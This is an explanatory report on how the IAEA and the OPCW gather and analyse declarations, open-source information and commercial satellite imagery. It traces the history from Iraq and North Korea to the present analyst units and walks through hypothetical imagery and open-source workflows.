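# Open-source and satellite imagery analysis inside the IAEA and the OPCW

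## What do the IAEA and the OPCW verify, and from what information?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna verifies that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones. Both agencies send inspectors to plants and laboratories, and both employ analysts at headquarters who read scientific journals, study commercial satellite images, examine videos and assess documents that governments provide. People who propose an international body to verify agreements on artificial intelligence often use one of these agencies as a model.

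### The two treaties

The nuclear system is based mainly on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the treaty, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This agreement applies safeguards, the agency's term for its verification measures, to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities.

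A state with a safeguards agreement sends the IAEA regular accounts of its nuclear material, notifies it before transferring material abroad, and supplies the design of each nuclear facility. Inspectors may visit those facilities to check the accounts and the designs. Most states have also accepted an additional protocol, a further agreement under which they report on uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and on the manufacture of certain equipment. The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", usually at 24 hours' notice, to places where the state has declared no nuclear material.

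This scheme only partly covers some states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and items. The five nuclear-weapon states have volunteered some of their civilian facilities for safeguards. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most duties under a comprehensive agreement. In 2005 the IAEA's governing board decided that the protocol's original text was a weakness in the system, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that still use that text.

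The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans every member from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. A new member must declare any chemical weapons it holds and any plant that has made them, then destroy both while OPCW inspectors watch. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared by then, so most routine inspections now take place in the chemical industry.

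The OPCW inspects the chemical industry because some ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. The Convention lists such substances in three schedules according to the risk they pose, and each year members declare the plants that handle them above certain quantities. Inspectors may visit a declared plant to check that its activities match the declaration.

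### The size of the two inspectorates

At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an additional protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Thirteen states still had the old version of the small quantities protocol. During 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 field verification activities at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations.

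The IAEA counted 848 staff from 95 countries in its safeguards work in 2023. *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the agency's magazine, put the core group of inspectors who regularly travel at about 275. Although the counts are about a year apart, they imply that roughly two thirds of the department does work other than inspection: analysing samples, maintaining cameras and seals, running computer systems, and evaluating information.

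The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025, because member states rejected a proposed increase to match inflation. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million of it, or 39% of the operational part, to nuclear verification.

The OPCW covers about as many states (193) as the IAEA on a much smaller budget. Its members approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, which is about a fifth of what the IAEA spends on verification. The OPCW (2025) plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its secretariat, the permanent international staff, has roughly 500 people. The members did not set a number of inspectors in the body of their budget decision and recorded only that they expected it to be "adequate".

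### Who decides that a state has broken its promise

Staff at both agencies gather facts and report them. Governments decide what the facts amount to.

The IAEA's Director General reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states, which judges whether a state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. If the Board finds non-compliance, the IAEA's Statute requires it to report this to the United Nations Security Council, which may impose sanctions but does not have to. The Statute sets no deadline for that report, so the Board can delay it, as the recent case of Iran shows.

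IAEA inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared locations in Iran, and the agency spent years asking for an explanation. In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a full assessment "based on all information available". The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) quotes that request and gives his conclusion that he could not rule out that nuclear material remained outside safeguards in Iran, and could not provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the Board went further and found Iran in non-compliance.

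The Board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States later explained, in the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that they had deferred the report to give Iran time to choose a different path. In the same statement, a year after the finding, they complained that Iran had not engaged with the IAEA on the outstanding questions at all. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

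The referral may achieve little, since Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool", and his mission accused the agency itself of politically influenced reporting. A vote among governments is political by design, and the timing of this one was plainly political too. Whether the secretariat described the uranium traces accurately is a separate question, and a state that disputes its description has to provide explanations, records and access.

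The OPCW divides the work similarly. Its staff report to an Executive Council of 41 member states, which answers to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat. In November 2025, 157 members took part in the Conference's session, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Both bodies consider doubts about compliance. The Conference can suspend a member's rights, and either body can bring a grave case to the United Nations.

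The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after OPCW investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons. In July 2026, with a new government in Damascus, the Executive Council adopted a draft decision on restoring those rights. Sixty-six states had co-sponsored the text, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). The OPCW's secretariat goes further than the IAEA's in one respect, because since 2019 its Investigation and Identification Team has named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, though the member states still decide the consequences.

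### Three classes of information

The IAEA sorts its information about a state by source. Its *Information collection and evaluation* lists three classes: information the state provides, information from the agency's safeguards activities, and "other relevant information".

The great majority of the information comes from the state's reports, including the material accounts, transfer notices and facility designs described above. The agency's activities add inspectors' measurements, camera recordings, the condition of seals, laboratory sample results, and the agency's evaluation of the state's accounts. Staff compare the two sets of information and ask the state to explain any inconsistencies.

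The last class covers everything else and has two parts, which are easy to confuse. Open-source information is generally available to the public, free or for a fee. It includes government documents, company publications, scientific papers, news, trade data and commercial satellite images of places such as reactor sites. IAEA staff routinely use these images to check what a state has reported and to plan visits. Third-party information is what another state or an outside organisation chooses to give the agency, and it often comes from intelligence work. In 2005, for example, the United States shared documents with the IAEA on alleged weapons research in Iran.

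Open-source and third-party information differ in how they reach the agency. A picture of a building is open-source information if the IAEA buys it from a satellite company, and third-party information if a government supplies it from its own reconnaissance satellite. Any member state can buy the commercial picture and check the agency's reading of it. When a government supplies the picture, the agency has to ask how that government obtained it, why it is offering the picture now and what it may have left out. The agency also may not be free to show the picture to the state concerned. The IAEA says that third-party information is a very small part of what it holds, and that it validates such material and corroborates it with other information.

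The OPCW's information also fits the same three classes reasonably well, though its routine work depends more on declarations and inspections of declared plants. It came to rely on videos, satellite images and other outside material mainly in its investigations in Syria.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

IAEA staff distinguish between a declaration's correctness (whether what it contains is true) and its completeness (whether it leaves anything out). The methods for checking the two differ a good deal.

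Correctness is easier to verify than completeness. If a state declares a certain number of spent fuel assemblies in a power plant's storage pond, inspectors go through the plant's records, then use a special camera from a bridge above the water to identify and count the assemblies. Between visits, seals and surveillance cameras show whether anyone has moved the fuel. Because inspectors know from the declaration where to look and what they should find, they can locate and measure any discrepancy.

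To confirm that a state has declared everything, the IAEA would have to establish that no other nuclear material or activity exists anywhere on the state's territory. Visits to declared sites cannot establish this, and the agency cannot inspect the whole country. It needs information about where to look, which the state's declaration will not provide if the state is hiding the place. Sometimes this information comes from the agency's own sampling, when a swab of dust contains particles that do not fit the declared activities. Often it has to come from outside, such as from a research paper on a process the state says it does not pursue, an export record for equipment with no declared use, a satellite image showing new construction, or a tip from another government. Such information is small in volume, but a single document that places centrifuges in an unlisted building may matter more than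 a year of accounting reports, if it is genuine.

The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect this distinction by covering either "all" nuclear material or only "declared" material. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that "all" nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. For another 61, it concluded only that "declared" material did, because its staff were still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. It also reached the narrower conclusion for 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol.

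The IAEA can use the narrower wording without accusing a state of wrongdoing. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some material it had declared earlier. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, regretted this and noted that the agency had found no sign of a proliferation concern.

Even the narrower conclusion depends on access, and the IAEA can no longer draw it for Iran. Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for a weapon. The IAEA has since been unable to verify this stockpile. In January 2026 it told Iran that it could not conclude that declared material had not been diverted without reports on the affected facilities and access to verify them (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks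 and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. A satellite image may show trucks at a tunnel entrance, but not how much uranium is inside, so outside information is a poor substitute for an inspector when checking whether a state's declarations are correct.

### Special inspections and challenge inspections

Both systems contain a stronger instrument for the case in which routine access leaves a serious doubt.

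The IAEA may ask for a special inspection when the information it has from a state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough to do its job. A special inspection can include places the state never declared. The agency carried one out in Romania in 1992, at the government's invitation, and asked to carry out another in North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused.

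Any member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand that the OPCW inspect any site in another member's territory, though no state has ever requested such a "challenge inspection". The accused state has no right to refuse, but it may protect secrets unrelated to the Convention. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

Drafters designed challenge inspections and special inspections for hidden sites, but both have contributed very little to finding them. It isn't clear why governments have left a power as strong as the challenge inspection unused for almost three decades. A state that demands one risks its reputation if inspectors find nothing, may have to reveal how it came by its suspicion, and makes a demand in return more likely. An IAEA request for a special inspection carries a similar risk, because a refusal creates a crisis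 that the Board has to handle.

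## Why did inspectorates begin to gather information of their own?

Until 1991 the IAEA relied almost entirely on what states told it. Even at a declared site, its inspectors went only where the state had declared nuclear material.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors had visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, for years. After Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and gave the IAEA much wider powers there. Inspectors could now walk through the whole of Tuwaitha, and its size surprised Dimitri Perricos, who headed their team. Before the war, inspectors had seen two reactors, a small store and a small laboratory for making fuel. Perricos, quoted by the Washington Institute, said there was also "a whole, new area" for research and development that no safeguards inspector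 had entered.

Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at Tuwaitha and elsewhere. In June 1991, inspectors photographed lorries hurrying away with parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes. The inspectors knew where to go because American satellites had followed the equipment.

Critics blamed the IAEA for missing Iraq's nuclear programme. *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, a British and German study from the late 1990s by Jasani, Richter and colleagues, attributed the failure mostly to a lack of information. When one country sells nuclear equipment to another, either may report the sale, and the IAEA then knows that there is something to inspect. If a state builds a plant by itself and does not report it, the agency can learn of the plant only from a better-informed government. Relying on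 other governments worked in Iraq because Iraq had just lost a war, but the study predicted that it would cause considerable political trouble elsewhere.

The IAEA formed a special group, the Action Team, for its work in Iraq. From the start, the team used aerial images from the U-2, an American high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft. Jacques Baute, who later headed the team, describes its methods in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews recorded by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). Inspectors studied the images before each visit, and Baute found them a tremendous help even for sites the team already knew. Governments also passed on intelligence, which went to the Director General or the head of the team, who then briefed only those who needed it. The IAEA had asked for much of this intelligence, usually after finding a gap in Iraq's declarations.

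The team gradually did more of the work itself. It wanted to show that it could still go anywhere in Iraq, so it drew up a list of "capable sites", factories and workshops with enough industrial equipment to support a weapons programme. At first it asked countries with reconnaissance satellites to suggest sites, but later its own analysts picked them out from the images. This seems to have been the first time IAEA staff used images to decide where to look, although a government still chose which images they got.

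### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear facilities the next month. North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and the results did not match this account.

Inspectors can tell when plutonium was extracted from spent fuel by measuring the americium-241 in a sample. Extraction removes the americium, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 in the sample slowly decays. Jasani and colleagues recount that the IAEA measured three different amounts of americium in the North Korean plutonium, indicating extractions in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea therefore probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

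The IAEA suspected that two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre held waste from the undeclared extractions. North Korea at first allowed some access. At the more important site, which was under military control, inspectors saw only one floor of a building that also had a floor below ground.

The United States supplied satellite images of the site, and on 22 February 1993 the secretariat showed them to the Board of Governors in a closed session. The images, taken over several years, indicated that North Korea had built the lower floor and then buried it. Three days later the Board supported Director General Hans Blix's demand for a special inspection of both sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, complaining that IAEA officials were acting on "intelligence information" that the United States had fabricated. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1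 April and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June and by the end of the year had agreed to a single inspection of its seven declared facilities, but it never opened the two suspected sites.

The evidence that the declaration was false came from the IAEA's own laboratory work. The images only helped to show where the missing waste might be, but they came from North Korea's chief enemy, and North Korea made them the centre of its complaint. Jasani and colleagues concluded that the agency needed independent information, and they argued that it could have supported its request with commercial images from the French SPOT satellites and from Russia. They were probably too optimistic about SPOT. Its sharpest images had a resolution of ten metres, so a fifty-metre building would have been only five pixels long. The Russian images, with a resolution of about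 two metres, would have been more useful.

### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC

The Security Council had assigned Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which started in 1991 with no aircraft, archive or permanent staff. The United States lent it the U-2, with American pilots, and Germany lent helicopters. Governments also lent most of the inspectors and the analysts in its small information unit in New York, and kept paying them. Several governments supplied intelligence as well. UNSCOM had little alternative in 1991, because nobody then sold images sharp enough for its work. This reliance on governments also meant that many of the people who handled UNSCOM's secrets would go back to jobs in their own governments.

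Iraq hid documents and equipment from the inspectors, and from 1996 UNSCOM listened to Iraqi radio traffic to try to find out how. It needed equipment and experts from national intelligence services to do this. The units that guarded Iraq's weapons secrets also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a recording made for disarmament could equally help someone who wanted to overthrow him.

In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the listening operation for its own intelligence. American officials replied that they had been helping UNSCOM do its job. In March the *Post* reported that American agents had placed eavesdropping equipment inside UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission. Iraq had made such accusations for years, and many governments had dismissed them.

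UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq before these disclosures. They withdrew on 16 December 1998, just before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq would not let them back. The disclosures made it very hard for any government to argue that UNSCOM should resume inspections. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

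The United Nations employed UNMOVIC's staff and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Blix, who had left the IAEA in 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman and ruled that governments could give it intelligence, through a single officer who dealt with their intelligence services, but would get none in return. UNMOVIC's own analysts also searched open sources and worked with commercial satellite images. James Keeley, a Canadian political scientist, notes that they drew on UNSCOM's picture archive as well.

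When UNMOVIC returned to Iraq in November 2002, it had commercial images. It still accepted flights by the U-2 and a French reconnaissance aircraft early in 2003, but it could now compare their pictures with the commercial ones. The one-way rule gave governments less reason to share information, since they got nothing back, but it is hard to see how an inspectorate could have worked in Iraq after 1999 without such a rule.

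### Programme 93+2 and the open-source centre

Meanwhile the IAEA was changing its ordinary safeguards, in states that had not been defeated in war. South Africa was a third case that added to the pressure. In March 1993 it disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT. It cooperated with the IAEA, but inspectors still had to work out from old records whether its account of past production was complete.

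The reform was called Programme 93+2 because it began in 1993 and the secretariat planned to finish its proposals within two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a safeguards textbook (Rosenthal, Fishbone et al., 2019), distinguishes the review of the IAEA's existing powers from the negotiation of new ones. Under its existing agreements, for instance, the agency could take environmental samples at places its inspectors already visited. It needed a new legal instrument for the wider reports and access that the additional protocol now provides.

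Early in the programme, in March 1994, the Director General's advisory group on safeguards recommended that the IAEA study whether it could use commercial satellite photographs, what they would cost and whether states would accept them. Acceptance was in doubt because many governments disliked the idea of an international body observing them from above. Blix responded at the 1995 conference that it did not seem reasonable for the agency to refrain from using information "that is available to the whole world". He preferred to buy images from several suppliers, or from an international satellite agency if one existed.

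The agency also had to handle all the new material. By July 1994, American national laboratories had prepared a report for the US Department of Energy on what IAEA staff needed to manage information (Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues, 1994, *End User Needs for Enhanced IAEA Safeguards Information Management Capabilities*).

The Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in May 1997, gave the agency more declarations to check, and these often covered things inspectors could not weigh or count. If a state reports its research on enrichment, for example, one way to test the report is to read what its scientists have published.

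The IAEA created a centre for this work alongside the protocol. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA*, by three of the agency's staff (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009), describes how the centre developed. The agency put the centre in the division that processed states' nuclear accounts and maintained the safeguards department's computers. Those accounts arrive in a fixed format, but news reports and scientific papers come in many languages, vary widely in reliability and may contain deliberate falsehoods. The division therefore retrained some of its staff and hired analysts with other skills. Part of the funding for this came from Member State Support Programmes, through which governments give the safeguards department money and experts beyond its regular budget.

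The centre mainly supported state evaluation, a regular review of everything the IAEA knows about one state, which began in the late 1990s. By 2009 the centre was compiling more than 100 files a year for these reviews. Barletta and colleagues describe the IAEA as changing from an auditor of declared material to an active collector of information. They also count 15 years of continual development up to 2009, which would mean the work began in about 1994, some three years before the protocol gave it a formal framework.

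### The first one-metre commercial images

Commercial satellites had photographed the earth since the 1970s, but too coarsely for most safeguards purposes. *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by IAEA staff, traces the improvement in resolution from 60 metres on the first Landsat, an American satellite, to ten metres on SPOT-1 in 1986, enough to detect the construction of a large nuclear complex. On 24 September 1999, an American company launched Ikonos, which the paper describes as the first commercial satellite with a resolution below one metre and the first that the agency considered suitable for safeguards. Others at the time put the figure at about one metre, the resolution at which the company sold its pictures.

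An analyst can begin to work out what a site is for from satellite images with one-metre resolution. Baute recalls that the IAEA received its first sample of such imagery at the end of 1999. The Action Team had a particular use for it because its inspectors had been out of Iraq for a year. Frankl, a member of the agency's staff, reports in a 2001 summary, *The Use of Overhead Imagery in Support of the IAEA Mandate*, that the team continued to develop its imagery work after December 1998, using the new images and a computer mapping system.

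Governments with spy satellites also benefited. Keeley points out that a government can find a suspicious site with its own satellite and then direct an international body to a commercial picture of it. The body can show that picture to others, while the government keeps its satellite's abilities secret. An inspectorate that buys its own pictures may therefore still rely on a government to tell it where to look.

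### The Swedish blueprint

In January 2000, a few months after the Ikonos launch, the IAEA received a plan for an imagery unit (Andersson 2000, in *IAEA Safeguards*). SSC Satellitbild, a Swedish satellite-imagery company, had carried out the study behind the plan, and Sweden's support programme had paid for it.

Andersson divided the work into four areas and suggested one person for each. One would produce "dossiers" on particular safeguards issues, to confirm or question other information. Another would prepare maps and images for inspectors before they travelled. A third would monitor wider areas for changes and undeclared facilities. The fourth would buy images and run the database, and would also lead the team, because that job involved most of the budget and outside contacts.

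The unit's staff would first search suppliers' catalogues and order an image, then fit it to a map grid and sharpen it by computer. They would interpret it using maps and literature, and give the result to inspectors for use in the field. The inspectors' notes and photographs would go back into the database for the next analyst. Andersson advised the IAEA to interpret the images itself, since someone who knows nuclear buildings will learn more from a picture than a general imagery specialist will.

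He illustrated the process with an invented country, Alphaland, which newspapers suspect of building a secret nuclear site. The analysts order a recent SPOT image and an older one from Landsat. They find two large building complexes, a patch of disturbed ground that might be spoil from tunnelling, and a runway that has grown from 800 to 1,200 metres in less than a year. The images show activity, but the analysts cannot tell what kind of site it is. The IAEA asks Alphaland for an explanation and orders sharper images from two companies, in case cloud obscures one set. The first images give the agency specific findings to raise with the government, where before it had only a rumour.

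The study costed units of three sizes. The middle one was the main proposal.

| Unit | Staff | Tasks a year | Images a year | Cost a year | Share of 1996 safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 3 | about 80 | 121 | $841,000 | 1.0% |
| Main proposal | 4 | about 145 | 244 | $1,437,000 | 1.6% |
| Enlarged | 5 | about 190 | 297 | $1,700,000 | 1.9% |

Images accounted for $902,000, or 63%, of the cost of the main proposal, at about $3,700 each. Computers and their maintenance came to $50,000. The price of the images included about 30% extra for a service in which suppliers would choose and prepare the pictures and bear the risk of cloud cover. A company in that trade had an obvious interest in recommending this service, though it also saved the unit much routine work.

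Keeley compared these figures with other estimates in a study of whether UN peacekeepers should have an imagery unit. Laurence Nardon had estimated that a unit to monitor a nuclear test ban would cost $6.5 million a year for 860 images, and F. R. Cleminson had separately estimated $4.4 million for 600. Both work out to about $7,500 per image with all costs included, compared with about $5,900 in Andersson's main proposal. A 1983 UN study had estimated that an international satellite agency handling 850 images a month would cost $25 million a year to run, even before it had its own ground stations. Keeley concluded that the cost was manageable and that states' political attitudes to an independent UN capability were a more serious obstacle.

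Andersson left open whether the IAEA should have one central unit or a separate one for each of the divisions that run inspections. A central unit would be cheaper and would make the best use of scarce experts. But the IAEA restricted what each division could know about the states that other divisions inspected, and a central team would see images of all those states. He advised the agency to decide after a first phase of 6 to 12 months, with three pilot studies that would cost about $167,000. The system would be fully operational after three years.

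He was firmer about staff, warning that their number would limit the unit's output more than anything else. The unit needed at least three people, because no single person was likely to have all the skills and work had to continue when someone was away. He preferred people who had produced intelligence to people with research qualifications in remote sensing. Inspectors and analysts would also train together for five weeks, spread over two years.

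### What the IAEA built

In the early 2000s the IAEA founded the Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit, a single central team that serves the whole safeguards department. This design was cheaper, but it meant the IAEA had to protect states' information inside the unit by other means.

In 2020 the IAEA acquired 1,264 commercial satellite images, about five times as many as in Andersson's main proposal and four times as many as in his largest. His four analysts would have handled about 60 images each in a year, and at that rate 1,264 images would need about 21 people. The comparison is rough, since software has improved and counting vehicles in an image takes less work than identifying an unknown building.

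Andersson had also expected images to save money by reducing the number of inspections. The IAEA still made 2,856 verifications in the field in 2020, when its staff spent 2,362 days in quarantine because of the pandemic. Baute described a different aim, which was for every inspector to be able to view a facility on screen before travelling to it. When he spoke, the IAEA lacked the money to buy recent images of every facility in the world and the analysts to study them.

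## How do the IAEA's imagery and open-source analysts work?

The IAEA's imagery and open-source analysts work in the safeguards department's Division of Information Management. The same division checks the reports states submit, so it handles all three classes of information about a state.

### The division and its staff

The division has four sections, according to the IAEA vacancy notice *Section Head (State Factor Analysis)(P5)*. The State Infrastructure Analysis Section studies satellite images. The State Factor Analysis Section collects and evaluates open-source information, including research papers and databases on nuclear trade. Staff in the Declared Information Analysis Section search states' material accounts and additional protocol declarations for discrepancies (IAEA, *Associate SG Information Analyst (State Declarations)(P2)*, 2026). The division also evaluates environmental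 samples and provides statistical analysis.

The notices give the grade of each post but not the number of analysts. Professional grades in the UN system run from P1 to P5. An associate open-source analyst, a junior post for which the IAEA has advertised several places at once, needs a degree and two years' experience. *Safeguards Information Analyst (Open Source)(P3)* raises this to five years and adds knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes from uranium mining to spent fuel. The most senior imagery post, advertised in *Senior Safeguards Analyst (Satellite Imagery)(P5)* (2024), requires a master's degree and ten years' work with satellite images.

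Gastelum, a former analyst who worked on open sources at the agency from 2009 to 2011, covered more than 20 countries a year and also produced a daily briefing for over 500 staff. As a rough estimate, ten analysts working at that rate could cover every state with a safeguards agreement, but each state would get at most two or three weeks of one person's time a year. In practice, the time needed ranges from far less than that for a state with a single hospital reactor to far more for a state with enrichment plants.

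When hiring imagery analysts, the IAEA looks first for skill with images. Its *Satellite Imagery Analyst (P3)* (2025) requires five years of practical image analysis and lists knowledge of the fuel cycle only as "preferred". Andersson had put more weight on knowing nuclear buildings. The agency tries to fill gaps in analysts' nuclear knowledge by sending them to uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors and waste stores, according to its *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, which lists the work the safeguards department wanted outside help with.

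IAEA staff may normally stay for no more than seven years. This harms imagery work because the successor to an analyst who has watched a site for years does not know what it looks like on an ordinary day. The 2022–2023 programme included a system for recording analysts' observations in a fixed format, which should make them easier for successors to find.

Analysts and inspectors meet mainly in state evaluation groups, one for each state. A country officer from the inspection side leads each group. According to the IAEA, a group usually has two to five people from the inspection divisions and one or two from the Division of Information Management, and laboratory and technical staff join when needed. Imagery analysts belong to the groups for states with complex nuclear industries. They also help inspectors plan visits and sometimes travel with them.

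### Resolution

The IAEA sorts satellite images into five classes by resolution, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car 4.5 metres long is 15 pixels long at 0.3 metres per pixel, but only 1.5 at 3 metres.

| IAEA class | Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels along a 4.5-metre car |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-high | under 0.3 m | more than 15 |
| Very high | 0.3–1 m | 15 to 4.5 |
| High | 1–5 m | 4.5 to 0.9 |
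| Medium | 5–10 m | 0.9 to 0.45 |
| Low | over 10 m | less than 0.45 |

If the car is 1.8 metres wide, it covers an area of 90 pixels at 0.3-metre resolution, enough to tell it from a lorry. At 3 metres it covers less than one pixel, and the analyst sees at most a faint spot that could equally be a container or a patch of fresh concrete.

Coarse images are still useful for detecting changes. A building of 60 by 30 metres covers 20 by 10 pixels at 3-metre resolution, so an analyst can see that it has been built, though not what it is for. Coarse images also contain much less data. An area five kilometres square takes about 280 million pixels at 0.3-metre resolution and 2.8 million at 3-metre resolution. A sensible way to watch many sites is therefore to check frequent coarse images for changes and order a sharp image of any site that has changed.

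### Optical, infrared and radar images

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, in a single broad band (panchromatic) or in several colours (multispectral). They show the shape of buildings, vehicles, roads and disturbed soil, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Judging by the duties in its 2025 vacancy notice, the agency uses these images for most of its analysis.

Minerals and chemicals that look alike to the eye often reflect the short-wave infrared part of sunlight differently. A hyperspectral sensor, which splits light into many narrow bands, can therefore help identify the material in a heap outside a mine. To make the identification, an analyst needs a library of how fuel-cycle materials reflect light, and the IAEA was still asking its partners for one in 2022.

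Thermal infrared images record the heat that objects give off. They can help show whether a plant is running, because most industrial processes release heat. The IAEA noted in its 2022–2023 programme that the thermal images then on sale were very coarse, but it expected sharper sensors to reach orbit before 2023.

A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records the echo, so it works at night and through cloud. The image shows shape, roughness and metal, but it doesn't look like a photograph, so people need training to read it. An analyst can also compare two radar passes over the same ground to detect small disturbances of the surface, such as vehicle marks on a track.

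The agency has adopted these newer sensors gradually and still needs outside support to use them as fully as it would like. In 2016, Quevenco wrote in *Completing the picture*, an article in the agency's magazine, that radar, infrared and satellite video could improve its analysis. In 2022, Wagman and Nicula-Golovei wrote in the same magazine, in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, that all three had done so. But the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still lists the use of radar, hyperspectral and thermal data among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support.

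### One image from request to report

In a hypothetical case, inspectors are planning a visit to a fuel fabrication plant in a state with an additional protocol. The state has sent the IAEA a map of the site with a description of each building, and the country officer wants to know whether the map is still accurate.

The IAEA buys satellite images from selected companies under standing contracts. The imagery analyst first searches the companies' archives for a recent image. Most of their satellites photograph a place only when a customer asks, so if there is no recent image, the IAEA orders one, which is called tasking.

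Next, staff process the image and fit it to map coordinates, so that each building falls in the same place in every picture of the site. If two images with 0.3-metre pixels are misaligned by 3 metres, every wall appears to have moved by ten pixels, and software that looks for changes will report false ones across the site.

The analyst then lays the declared site plan over the image and finds an annexe of 40 by 25 metres that is missing from the plan. The annexe covers about 133 by 83 pixels in a sharp image, so the analyst can be sure it exists. Older images show bare ground in March and foundations in June, so construction began between those months.

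Working out what the annexe is for takes longer. The analyst looks at its height, ventilation, power supply, fencing and road access, and checks them against the state's declarations and open-source information about the company. The company may have announced a new warehouse last year, or the state may have reported the annexe in an update not yet added to the site file. A careful report separates what the image shows (a building of a certain size, finished by a certain month) from what the analyst infers (probably storage).

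A senior analyst reviews the draft for relevance, objectivity and completeness. It then goes to the inspectors and the state evaluation group, who decide how to respond. They can ask the state for an explanation, or the inspectors can ask to see the annexe when they visit. If the inspectors find pallets of packing material inside, the analyst records this for anyone who later asks about the building.

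Besides checking declarations and planning visits, as in this case, the IAEA routinely uses images to monitor known nuclear sites and look for undeclared activities, according to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei. Looking for undeclared activities is much harder because there is no site plan to lay over the image and often no particular place to photograph.

### One article from collection to state evaluation

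Open-source analysts, by contrast, receive far more material than they can read. They manage it with the Open Source Information System (OSIS), a database the division has kept since the mid-1990s. *OSIS 2.0* (Skoeld, 2018) describes how staff used to search the internet by hand, print pages to PDF and run scripts to load the files. In early 2018 the division launched a new version, built in-house, that monitors sources continuously and collects and formats the material automatically.

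Suppose a university in a state with no declared enrichment research publishes a paper on separating isotopes with lasers. OSIS collects the paper from the journal's website and puts it in an analyst's queue. The analyst decides whether it is relevant, which subject it belongs under and who should see it. Skoeld writes that the division deliberately left these decisions to people, and asks how far automation can go before it makes the work less reliable.

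If the analyst judges the paper relevant, it goes into the division's open-source library and the agency's file on that state. It may also appear in Open Source Highlights, a newsletter the division sends to safeguards staff every working day. An enrichment expert then assesses the paper. Isotope separation has medical uses, and the additional protocol exempts basic research, so the state may have had no duty to report the work. The authors' other papers, their funding and the scale of their equipment help the expert decide whether it did.

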